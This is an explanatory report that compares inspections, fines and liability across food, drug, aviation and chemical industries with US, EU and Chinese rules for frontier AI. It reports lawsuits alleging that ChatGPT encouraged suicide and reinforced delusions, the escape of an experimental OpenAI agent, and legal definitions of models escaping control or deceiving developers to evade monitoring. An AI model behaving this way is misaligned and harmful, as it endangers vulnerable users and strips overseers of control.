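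Foreign factories make many of the drugs that Americans take, but FDA inspections abroad have been weaker than those in the United States. According to GAO's *Drug Safety*, the FDA almost always arrived unannounced at American factories but generally warned foreign ones up to 12 weeks ahead. Inspectors abroad also relied on translators supplied by the company they were inspecting. The FDA said in May 2025 that it would make more surprise visits abroad.

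The FDA also has trouble staffing its foreign inspections. In November 2021, GAO found that eight of the agency's 20 positions for investigators who inspect only foreign drug factories were vacant. GAO still reported significant vacancies in February 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged* (2025). Other FDA investigators also travel abroad, so these positions alone can't be used to work out the number of inspectors per factory.

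China sets firmer intervals, requiring regulators to inspect makers of vaccines, blood products and other high-risk drugs at least once a year. EU inspectors normally return to a drug factory within about three years. The EU and the United States accept many of each other's inspections.

### Aircraft makers and airlines

The law does not set a single interval at which the FAA must visit aircraft factories or airlines. The FAA plans inspections by risk and assigns permanent teams to the largest companies. It has roughly 4,000 safety inspectors, but they also oversee repair stations, pilots and flying schools, so dividing that total by the number of airlines would overstate how many inspectors each airline has. An airline's own mechanics do most of the routine checks on its aircraft, following a schedule that the FAA has accepted.

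A team assigned to a factory can still miss problems. In January 2024, a panel blew off a new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The FAA then carried out 89 checks of Boeing's production, and the company failed 33 of them. The agency also set a goal of 55 inspectors at the factories of Boeing and its main fuselage supplier, about twice as many as before.

In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed fewer than 400 of the FAA's probationary employees. The Transportation Secretary said none were air traffic controllers or critical safety staff. The effect on inspections is unclear, partly because the FAA doesn't publish a simple completion rate like the one for food factories. European rules require national authorities to review an airline's whole operation, normally every two years, or less often if it has a good safety record.

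### Chemical plants

Several regulators inspect American chemical plants, on different schedules. EPA policy calls for a full inspection of the largest air polluters every two years, and the law sets the same interval for private sites that treat or dispose of hazardous waste. About 12,000 sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must have a plan to prevent accidents, but there is no fixed schedule for inspecting those plans.

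State agencies do most environmental inspections, and there is no national figure for how many chemical plants the authorities inspect on time. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers, has so few inspectors that it would need more than 180 years to visit every workplace under its authority once, according to a 2025 estimate by the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation. The agency pays more attention to dangerous plants than to offices, so it probably inspects chemical plants much more often than that.

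The EPA said in July 2025 that its workforce would fall to 12,448, down 23 percent from 16,155 that January. The cut is likely to reduce inspections, but these totals include many employees who don't inspect factories.

The EU sets stricter intervals for plants where a major accident could happen. Authorities should inspect the most dangerous sites every year and less dangerous ones every three years, unless a systematic risk assessment justifies a different schedule.

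### Reporting harm and stopping sales

Companies must also report certain problems themselves. The table gives the main American deadlines.

| Industry | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged food | Food likely to cause serious harm | 24 hours |
| Meat and poultry | Unsafe or mislabelled products already shipped | 24 hours |
| Drugs | Contamination and some other quality defects | 3 working days |
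| Drugs | Serious side effects not listed on the label | 15 days |
| Aircraft makers | Specified dangerous failures and defects | 24 hours after confirming them |
| Airlines | Accidents | Immediately |
| Chemicals | Large releases of hazardous substances | Immediately |
| Chemicals | Accidental releases that cause death, serious injury or major damage | 8 hours |
| Chemicals | New evidence that a substance poses a substantial risk | 30 days |

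Most of these deadlines start when the company learns of or confirms a problem, so a company that doesn't look for problems may have little to report. Inspections partly make up for this, because inspectors can read complaint files and test results that a company never sent in.

Regulators can't always order a recall, even when they know a product is dangerous. The FDA can order a food recall, but it has no general power to recall drugs. USDA can't order a meat recall, although it can seize meat or stop a plant by withdrawing its inspectors. Companies usually recall products when asked, since refusing would risk seizures and bad publicity. USDA recorded 37 recalls in fiscal 2025, covering more than 72 million pounds of meat and poultry. Perrone counted more than 480 food recalls in FDA figures for the first 11 months of fiscal 2026.

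Aviation regulators can act fastest. After a UPS MD-11 cargo plane crashed in Kentucky on 4 November 2025, the FAA grounded all MD-11s within four days. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day, the EU within two days and the FAA after three.

It usually takes much longer to withdraw a drug's approval. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial published in 2019 found that it didn't work, and the FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. The health secretary can suspend approval immediately, but only if a drug poses an imminent hazard.

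Removing an existing chemical can take even longer, because the EPA normally has to assess its risks and write a new regulation. The EPA chose the solvent methylene chloride for review in 2016 and banned most uses in 2024.

### Fines in law and in practice

The FDA can't impose fines for most food and drug violations. It usually sends a warning letter, blocks imports or asks a court to stop production. In serious cases the Justice Department can prosecute. The standard maximum fine for a company convicted of a federal felony is $500,000 per offence, but a court can instead fine it up to twice the money gained or lost through the crime.

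HHS OIG describes an FDA inspection of a discount retailer in Arkansas that found live rats, dead birds and records of more than 2,300 rodent captures in six months. The details match those of a Family Dollar warehouse. The company pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to a fine and forfeiture totalling $41.675 million, the largest criminal penalty ever in an American food safety case. It began receiving reports of pests in August 2020, but the FDA inspection that ended shipments did not take place until January 2022.

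The drug maker Fresenius Kabi Oncology agreed in 2021 to pay $50 million after managers at its factory in India had staff delete and hide records before an FDA inspection. Advance notice makes this kind of deception easier.

The basic maximum fine for an aviation company is $75,000 per violation, but a single problem can produce hundreds of violations. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the 2024 panel accident. The FAA also alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured a colleague, who was checking aircraft on the agency's behalf, to approve one that didn't meet FAA standards. The proposed fine equals less than half an hour of Boeing's 2024 revenue, which was $66.5 billion. The FAA's limit on 737 MAX production after the accident probably cost Boeing far more. In a separate criminal case over the two earlier 737 MAX crashes, Boeing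 agreed in 2025 to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion.

Chemical companies face fines of up to $124,426 per day for each violation of the Clean Air Act, or about $45 million for a violation that lasts a year. In 2024, TPC Group agreed to pay more than $30 million in criminal and civil penalties over explosions at its Texas plant in 2019, which forced tens of thousands of people to evacuate.

Penalties in China can be much harsher. In 2018, Chinese authorities imposed penalties of 9.1 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) on Changchun Changsheng after a surprise inspection found that the company had falsified records for its rabies vaccine. China also executed two people for their part in the 2008 contaminated milk powder scandal.

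The EU caps some fines at a percentage of a company's sales, for drug companies as well as AI developers. It can fine a drug company up to 5 percent of its EU sales for breaking certain conditions of its approval. But the European Commission's first case under that rule, opened against Roche in 2012, ended five years later without a fine.

### What a fine is worth when detection is unlikely

Suppose that a food factory could save $200,000 a year by neglecting sanitation. If it faced the 13.5 percent chance of an FDA inspection in 2023, and an inspector always noticed the problem and a court always imposed the standard $500,000 maximum, the expected penalty (the chance of paying times the fine) would be

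0.135 × $500,000 = $67,500

The factory would still be $132,500 better off. The fine would have to be about $1.5 million ($200,000 ÷ 0.135) for the expected penalty to equal the saving.

In practice, the chance of paying a fine is much smaller. The FDA found significant violations at 56 facilities in 2023, or 0.6 percent of those it inspected, and few of these lead to prosecution. If one in ten detected violations led to the maximum fine, the expected penalty would fall to $6,750.

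If a slaughterhouse faced the same fine but had a 90 percent chance of detection because an inspector was always there, its expected penalty would be $450,000, assuming every detection led to the maximum. More frequent inspection would therefore raise the expected penalty as much as a fine nearly seven times as large.

The calculation leaves out other reasons to keep a factory clean. An outbreak can expose a violation that no inspector saw, and a recall or a lost supermarket contract may cost more than a fine. Inspectors also choose factories partly by their past record, so a company with earlier violations should be more likely than average to be inspected. But HHS OIG found that the FDA didn't reinspect within six months after 91 percent of significant violations.

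The table compares American inspections and penalties.

| Industry | Required inspection | Rate achieved | Inspectors | Maximum fine | Large recent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughterhouses | Whenever the plant slaughters animals | Continuous | About 1 per plant | $500,000 per felony, or twice the gain or loss | USDA suspended a Boar's Head plant, 2024 |
| Other food factories | Every 3 or 5 years | 13.5% in 2023 | 1 per 174 domestic facilities | Same as above | Family Dollar, $41.7 million |
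| Restaurants, New York City | Every year (city target) | 69.7% in fiscal 2025 | Continuing shortage | Set by the city, which can also close a restaurant | None comparable |
| Drug factories | No fixed interval | About 1 in 6 in 2023 | No reliable ratio | Same as for food | Fresenius Kabi Oncology, $50 million |
| Aircraft makers and airlines | No fixed interval | No published rate | Permanent teams at the largest firms | $75,000 per violation | Boeing, $3.1 million proposed by the FAA; $1.1 billion criminal settlement |
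| Chemical plants | Every 2 years for the largest air polluters | No national rate | Several agencies; no reliable ratio | $124,426 per day for each air violation | TPC Group, more than $30 million |

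## How much does legal liability add to the burden?

The damages a company pays to people it has harmed can be much larger than a fine. In 2007 the drug maker Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims that its painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. That is almost 100 times what Fresenius Kabi Oncology paid for hiding records from the FDA. In 2023 the manufacturer 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion over PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals that contaminated drinking water.

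The compliance-cost measures described earlier exclude damages. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits, estimated that injury claims cost the United States $529 billion in 2022, about 2 percent of the economy. That figure includes claims from car accidents and doesn't show what any one industry pays.

### Negligence, strict liability and insurance

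In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of when a company is negligent. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the size of the harm and *P* the amount by which the precaution reduces the chance of that harm. A company is careless if it skips the precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that a chemical leak would do $100 million of damage and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. A valve that costs $500,000 a year would cut the chance to 1 percent. The valve prevents an average of $1 million of damage a year (0.01 × $100 million), so a factory without it is negligent.

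Even with the valve, leaks would cause an average of $1 million of damage a year. Under negligence, the neighbours bear that loss because the factory took reasonable care. Strict liability makes the factory pay, which gives it a reason to make less of the chemical or look for a safer one.

Strict product liability still requires a defect. A sandwich contaminated with salmonella clearly has one. When the claim is about a faulty design or a missing warning, American courts often ask whether the maker had a reasonable alternative, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

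Legislatures can limit liability by capping damages or setting a deadline for claims. They can also make companies buy insurance so that victims get paid. An insurer may charge careless companies more, but insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful because the insurer pays for accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. American nuclear power plants have both a cap and compulsory insurance. Each site must carry $500 million of cover, and after a larger accident all the reactor operators share the cost, up to a total of about $16 billion.

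### Claims against the four industries

Victims of contaminated food usually don't have to prove carelessness, but they must show which food made them ill. That is hard when symptoms begin days after a meal. Department of Agriculture economists studied 175 jury verdicts on food poisoning from 1988 to 1997 and found that victims won 31 percent, with a median award of about $25,000. Even victims with strong evidence may get little if the company is small. The Peanut Corporation of America went bankrupt in 2009 after a salmonella outbreak linked to nine deaths, and more than 100 claimants shared $12 million from its insurance.

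Drug companies face much larger claims, as the Vioxx settlement shows, but vaccine makers have special protection. Lawsuits in the 1980s led several companies to stop making childhood vaccines, so Congress set up a compensation fund in 1986. The fund gets its money from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. Injured people must apply to the fund before they sue. They don't have to prove a defect or carelessness, but the fund pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. It has paid out more than $5 billion. People who reject its decision can still go to court, but in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that they can't argue that a vaccine should have had a safer design.

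Under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that covers passengers' claims on most international flights, an airline must pay for proven losses from a passenger's death or injury up to about $200,000, even if it did nothing wrong. Above that amount, it can avoid paying by proving that it wasn't negligent. American law also requires airlines to carry insurance equal to $300,000 times three-quarters of the number of seats on an aircraft, or $45 million for a 200-seat aircraft.

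Makers of small aircraft have a different protection, which bars most claims against them once an aircraft is 18 years old. Congress introduced it after deliveries in the United States fell from more than 17,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994, a decline that manufacturers blamed on lawsuits over old aircraft. Cessna, which had stopped making small piston aircraft in 1986, then started again. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok later found that aircraft were less likely to have an accident after passing the 18-year limit. They suggested that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

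Chemical companies have the broadest liability of the four. Under the Superfund law of 1980, a company that sent hazardous waste to a site may have to pay for the cleanup, even if it was careful and the disposal was legal at the time. Current owners of the land can be liable too. If nobody can divide the damage among several polluters, the government can make any one of them pay the whole bill.

### When approval protects the maker

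Strict approval before sale sometimes protects a manufacturer from later lawsuits. In the United States, this protection comes mainly from pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Most injury claims rest on state law, so a manufacturer can argue that a state jury has no power to overrule a federal agency.

| Product | Federal check before sale | Protection from injury claims |
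|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | FDA approval | Compensation fund first; no design claims |
| High-risk medical devices | FDA approval | Most state claims barred |
| Generic drugs | Simplified FDA approval | Most claims about labels and design barred |
| Brand-name drugs | FDA approval | Limited |
| Small aircraft | FAA certificates | Most claims barred after 18 years |
| Airliners | FAA certificates | No general protection |
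| Industrial chemicals | EPA finding | No general protection |
| Most packaged food | None | No general protection |

Medical devices give the clearest example of the trade-off between regulation and liability. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocks most state-law claims over devices approved through the FDA's full process. In 1996 it had allowed such claims over a device that reached the market through a simpler route, in which the FDA mainly checks that a new device resembles an existing one.

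But approval doesn't always protect the maker from lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that patients can usually sue brand-name drug companies over inadequate warnings, because those companies can strengthen a label without waiting for the FDA. Generic manufacturers have to copy the brand-name label, so in 2011 the court blocked similar claims against them. Two patients harmed by the same ingredient can have different rights depending on whether they took the brand-name or generic version. Brand-name drug companies and airliner manufacturers face both strict approval and large claims, so a composite index should score liability separately instead of assuming that it offsets approval.

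### American lawsuits against AI companies

The best-known case against an AI developer concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. According to AEI, OpenAI argues in its defence that ChatGPT directed him to crisis hotlines and trusted people more than 100 times.

In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI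 would be legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

Other cases involve violence and medical advice. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, 2026). OpenAI has asked another federal court to dismiss a claim over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce her medication before she died (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

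State governments are suing OpenAI too. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). A state can win that argument without proving that ChatGPT is a defective product. Iowa has added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In November, Oregon filed a $2 billion suit linking ChatGPT's age checks and parental controls to a school shooting in Canada (EconoTimes, *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit*, 2026).

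The outcomes so far are little guide to how much developers will have to pay. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' cases, but the companies didn't disclose the terms or admit liability. Plaintiffs have done better against social media companies. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. That verdict weakens Sharma's point that plaintiffs rarely succeed against technology companies.

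A lawsuit can also work like regulation long before a verdict. In April 2026, a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, the judge ruled that his account would stay blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

### Whether a chatbot is a product

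Strict product liability traditionally covers physical goods, and American courts have hesitated to extend it to software, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. If a court treats a chatbot as a service, users who sue generally have to prove negligence.

In 2025 a federal court in Florida partly extended strict liability to chatbots. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the court treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Character.AI settled this and other cases, so no higher court reviewed the distinction.

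The distinction between an app's features and the ideas it expresses may be hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly a feature. But the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, told KQED that ChatGPT led his son to believe that a person of his character would suffer. He said that "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the ancient Greek idea of a flourishing life, came up 32 times in three sessions. OpenAI could describe those conversations as ideas, while the family could blame a design that kept returning to the subject.

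Plaintiffs' lawyers allege negligence as well as strict liability in case a court decides that strict liability doesn't apply. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn under both theories. The plaintiffs must also prove that the chatbot caused the harm, and developers may argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects what a chatbot writes.

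Some legislators want to settle these questions by statute. A California law in force since January 2026 stops developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the system acted autonomously. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead protect developers of AI used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals from many claims if they published information about how their models work and where they fail. Unlike makers of high-risk medical devices, these developers would not need a regulator's approval to get this protection.

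### The European Union's new rules

EU law has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since 1985, and lawmakers updated the rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. A developer can be liable for faulty updates, and for failing to provide security updates while it still controls the software. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian practitioner,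 argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that these rules matter more than the AI Act for small firms that write software.

A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable as a manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying model can be liable too. But lost money alone doesn't count as damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. Developers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. The defence could matter a lot for frontier AI, since researchers are still working out how to test for dangerous capabilities.

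National parliaments have to write the directive into their own law, and some are late. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky. Until a law passes, Austrian victims generally can't rely directly on the directive against a private company.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability. It would have helped victims who had to prove fault, by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari says the AI Act is enough.

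The Product Liability Directive would not cover the case of OpenAI's escaped agent. The agent was not on the market, and the directive doesn't compensate businesses such as Hugging Face for damage to data they use professionally. Hugging Face would have to rely on contract law or ordinary national rules on fault. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a wider debate about harm that occurs before commercial release. According to Stanciuc, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

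### Chinese court rulings

China's Civil Code makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but a Chinese court has declined to treat a chatbot as a product. A user sued after a chatbot gave him false information about a university campus and then promised him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim for 9,999 yuan. It held that an AI system can't make a binding promise and that the chatbot was a service, so the user had to prove the provider was at fault. The provider had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them.

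Chinese courts have found AI companies liable in copyright cases, though for small sums. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) after its service generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court said the company should have warned users and given copyright holders a way to complain. Such rulings can change how a service works, but damages of this size are negligible for a large developer.

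### Could insurers regulate frontier AI?

Some legal scholars argue that insurers could do part of a regulator's job. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents can inspect a developer, charge more for risky behaviour or refuse cover. Trout (2025) finds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this could reduce the risk of AI catastrophes, but only under certain conditions. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

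Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh moral hazard. Trout points out that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking instead of real precautions. He proposes legally requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. With no rivals, it would have less reason to cut prices or lower its standards. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because it would then be judging its own safety.

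Insurance does little of this at present. Trout reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, but policies almost always exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. More insurers are adding exclusions for AI.

A more basic objection is that an AI disaster could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion. If a disaster with probability *p* would cause damage *L*, and the developer can pay at most *A*, the developer's expected loss is *p* times the smaller of *L* and *A*. The table assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year and a developer that can pay $100 billion, including insurance.

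| Damage from the disaster | Expected harm per year | Developer's expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million |

If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, spending $300 million a year to prevent it would be an excellent investment for society but a bad one for the developer. Requiring $20 billion of insurance would barely change that, because a fair premium would be only $20 million a year.

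Trout accepts that commercial insurers can't cover the worst disasters, but he thinks precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make the largest ones less likely. He also doubts that limited assets are the main problem. Companies such as Google and Microsoft could survive a $20 billion claim, although he thought in 2025 that many start-ups could not. He expects the race for market share and founders' overconfidence to distort decisions more, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

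Trout has suggested that the government insure against disasters that commercial insurance cannot cover and charge developers a premium based on risk. If the annual chance of such a disaster were 1 in 1,000, a fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $1 billion a year. At 1 in 100,000, it would be $10 million. Insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to help them judge which figure is closer.

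## What must frontier AI developers do in the United States?

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI, so the binding rules come from California, New York and Illinois. These states mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The federal government relies on voluntary testing, but in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

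### What California requires

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and became the pattern for the other two. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

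A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles the risks of using its models internally. It only has to cover "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

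- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The framework is like the food safety plan that a peanut butter factory writes for itself. The developer must set thresholds for dangerous capabilities but can choose where to set them. One company might promise extra safeguards for any model that helps a trained biologist make a pathogen, while another might promise them only for a model that can guide a beginner. Both would comply if they followed their own frameworks. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

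The public can read an AI company's framework, except for trade secrets and security details the company removes, whereas a factory doesn't publish its food safety plan. But an FDA inspector can visit the factory and check whether staff follow the plan. SB 53 gives no official a similar right to enter an AI laboratory.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially change an existing one. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The requirement is weaker than premarket notification because developers can publish the report on the day of release and no regulator has to respond.

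SB 53 is stricter than chemical regulation about what happens before release. A company that makes small amounts of a new chemical for research doesn't have to notify the EPA, but large AI developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule.

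The law also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for warning the authorities about a serious danger, and a large developer must give them a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. If an employee shows that their warning contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

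### What counts as an incident

Frontier developers in California must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition has four parts:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this results in death or injury.
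- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The escape of OpenAI's experimental agent in July 2026 might not meet this definition. The agent isn't known to have injured anyone, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report the escape only if the agent had deceived the company to get past its controls and the model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

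California's law covers disasters and leaves ordinary injuries to the courts. The suicides in the lawsuits against OpenAI probably wouldn't count as reportable incidents, since the families mostly blame the way ChatGPT talked to users rather than a loss of control. Drug companies, like AI developers under California's law, have 15 days to make a report, but they must report a serious side effect that isn't on the label even if only one patient has had it.

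### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act dropped the ban, cut the fines by 90 percent and adopted most of California's definitions. It also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

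*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared these laws with three other state bills and with international and industry frameworks. It found that the strictest proposals failed and that more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's first bill required independent evaluation and protected whistleblowers, but the final version contained neither provision.

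Illinois has kept independent audits in its law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The audits won't be compulsory until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, sets out how the audits work. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

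The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether a model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. This resembles the FAA's reliance on Boeing's own engineers, although an outside auditor should be more independent than an employee.

Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement each year, starting in January 2027. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without one. The statement must name the company's major owners and its contacts for the government, and the developer must pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The state has no power to reject a developer because its models are dangerous, so the requirement is closer to the registration that food factories need than to a licence, although food factories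 register for free. Developers that fail to file face a fine of $1,000 a day.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
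| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Published summaries of these laws contain errors. CSIS, for example, says Illinois gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, but the bill allows only 72 hours. CSIS also says SB 53 takes effect in January 2027, although the National Law Review lists obligations under the law that already apply.

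### What a violation costs

A $1 million fine equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, and about ten minutes of revenue for one that makes $50 billion a year. A large developer that could save $5 million by skipping a test promised in its framework would still save money even if it were certain to be caught, provided a court treated the omission as a single violation.

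The fines apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers in California must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't. This gap probably matters little, because a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations usually has high revenue or a rich parent company. A well-funded start-up with no sales yet would be an exception.

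SB 53 doesn't let the Attorney General block a release or order a recall. In food, drugs and aviation, the power to stop sales often matters more than the fine, as Boeing found when the FAA limited its production. A company that breaks its own framework may still be sued under other laws. False claims about safety can lead to a consumer protection case, such as the one eight states brought against OpenAI in October 2026, and a broken promise may help a victim prove negligence.

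### Which models the laws cover

All three states set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and many leading models fall below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, including some that were more capable than any earlier model.

The way the states define training computation could have closed this gap. A developer must count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change. Suppose that a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is

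6 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 9 × 10^25

and the model isn't covered. If the company later improves the same model with 2 × 10^25 more operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and the new version is a frontier model. But if the company instead trains a replacement from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations, the count starts again at zero, however capable the replacement is.

Most of Anthropic's models are still below the threshold under this definition. According to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company's figures already include reinforcement learning and other later training. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are therefore not frontier models under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

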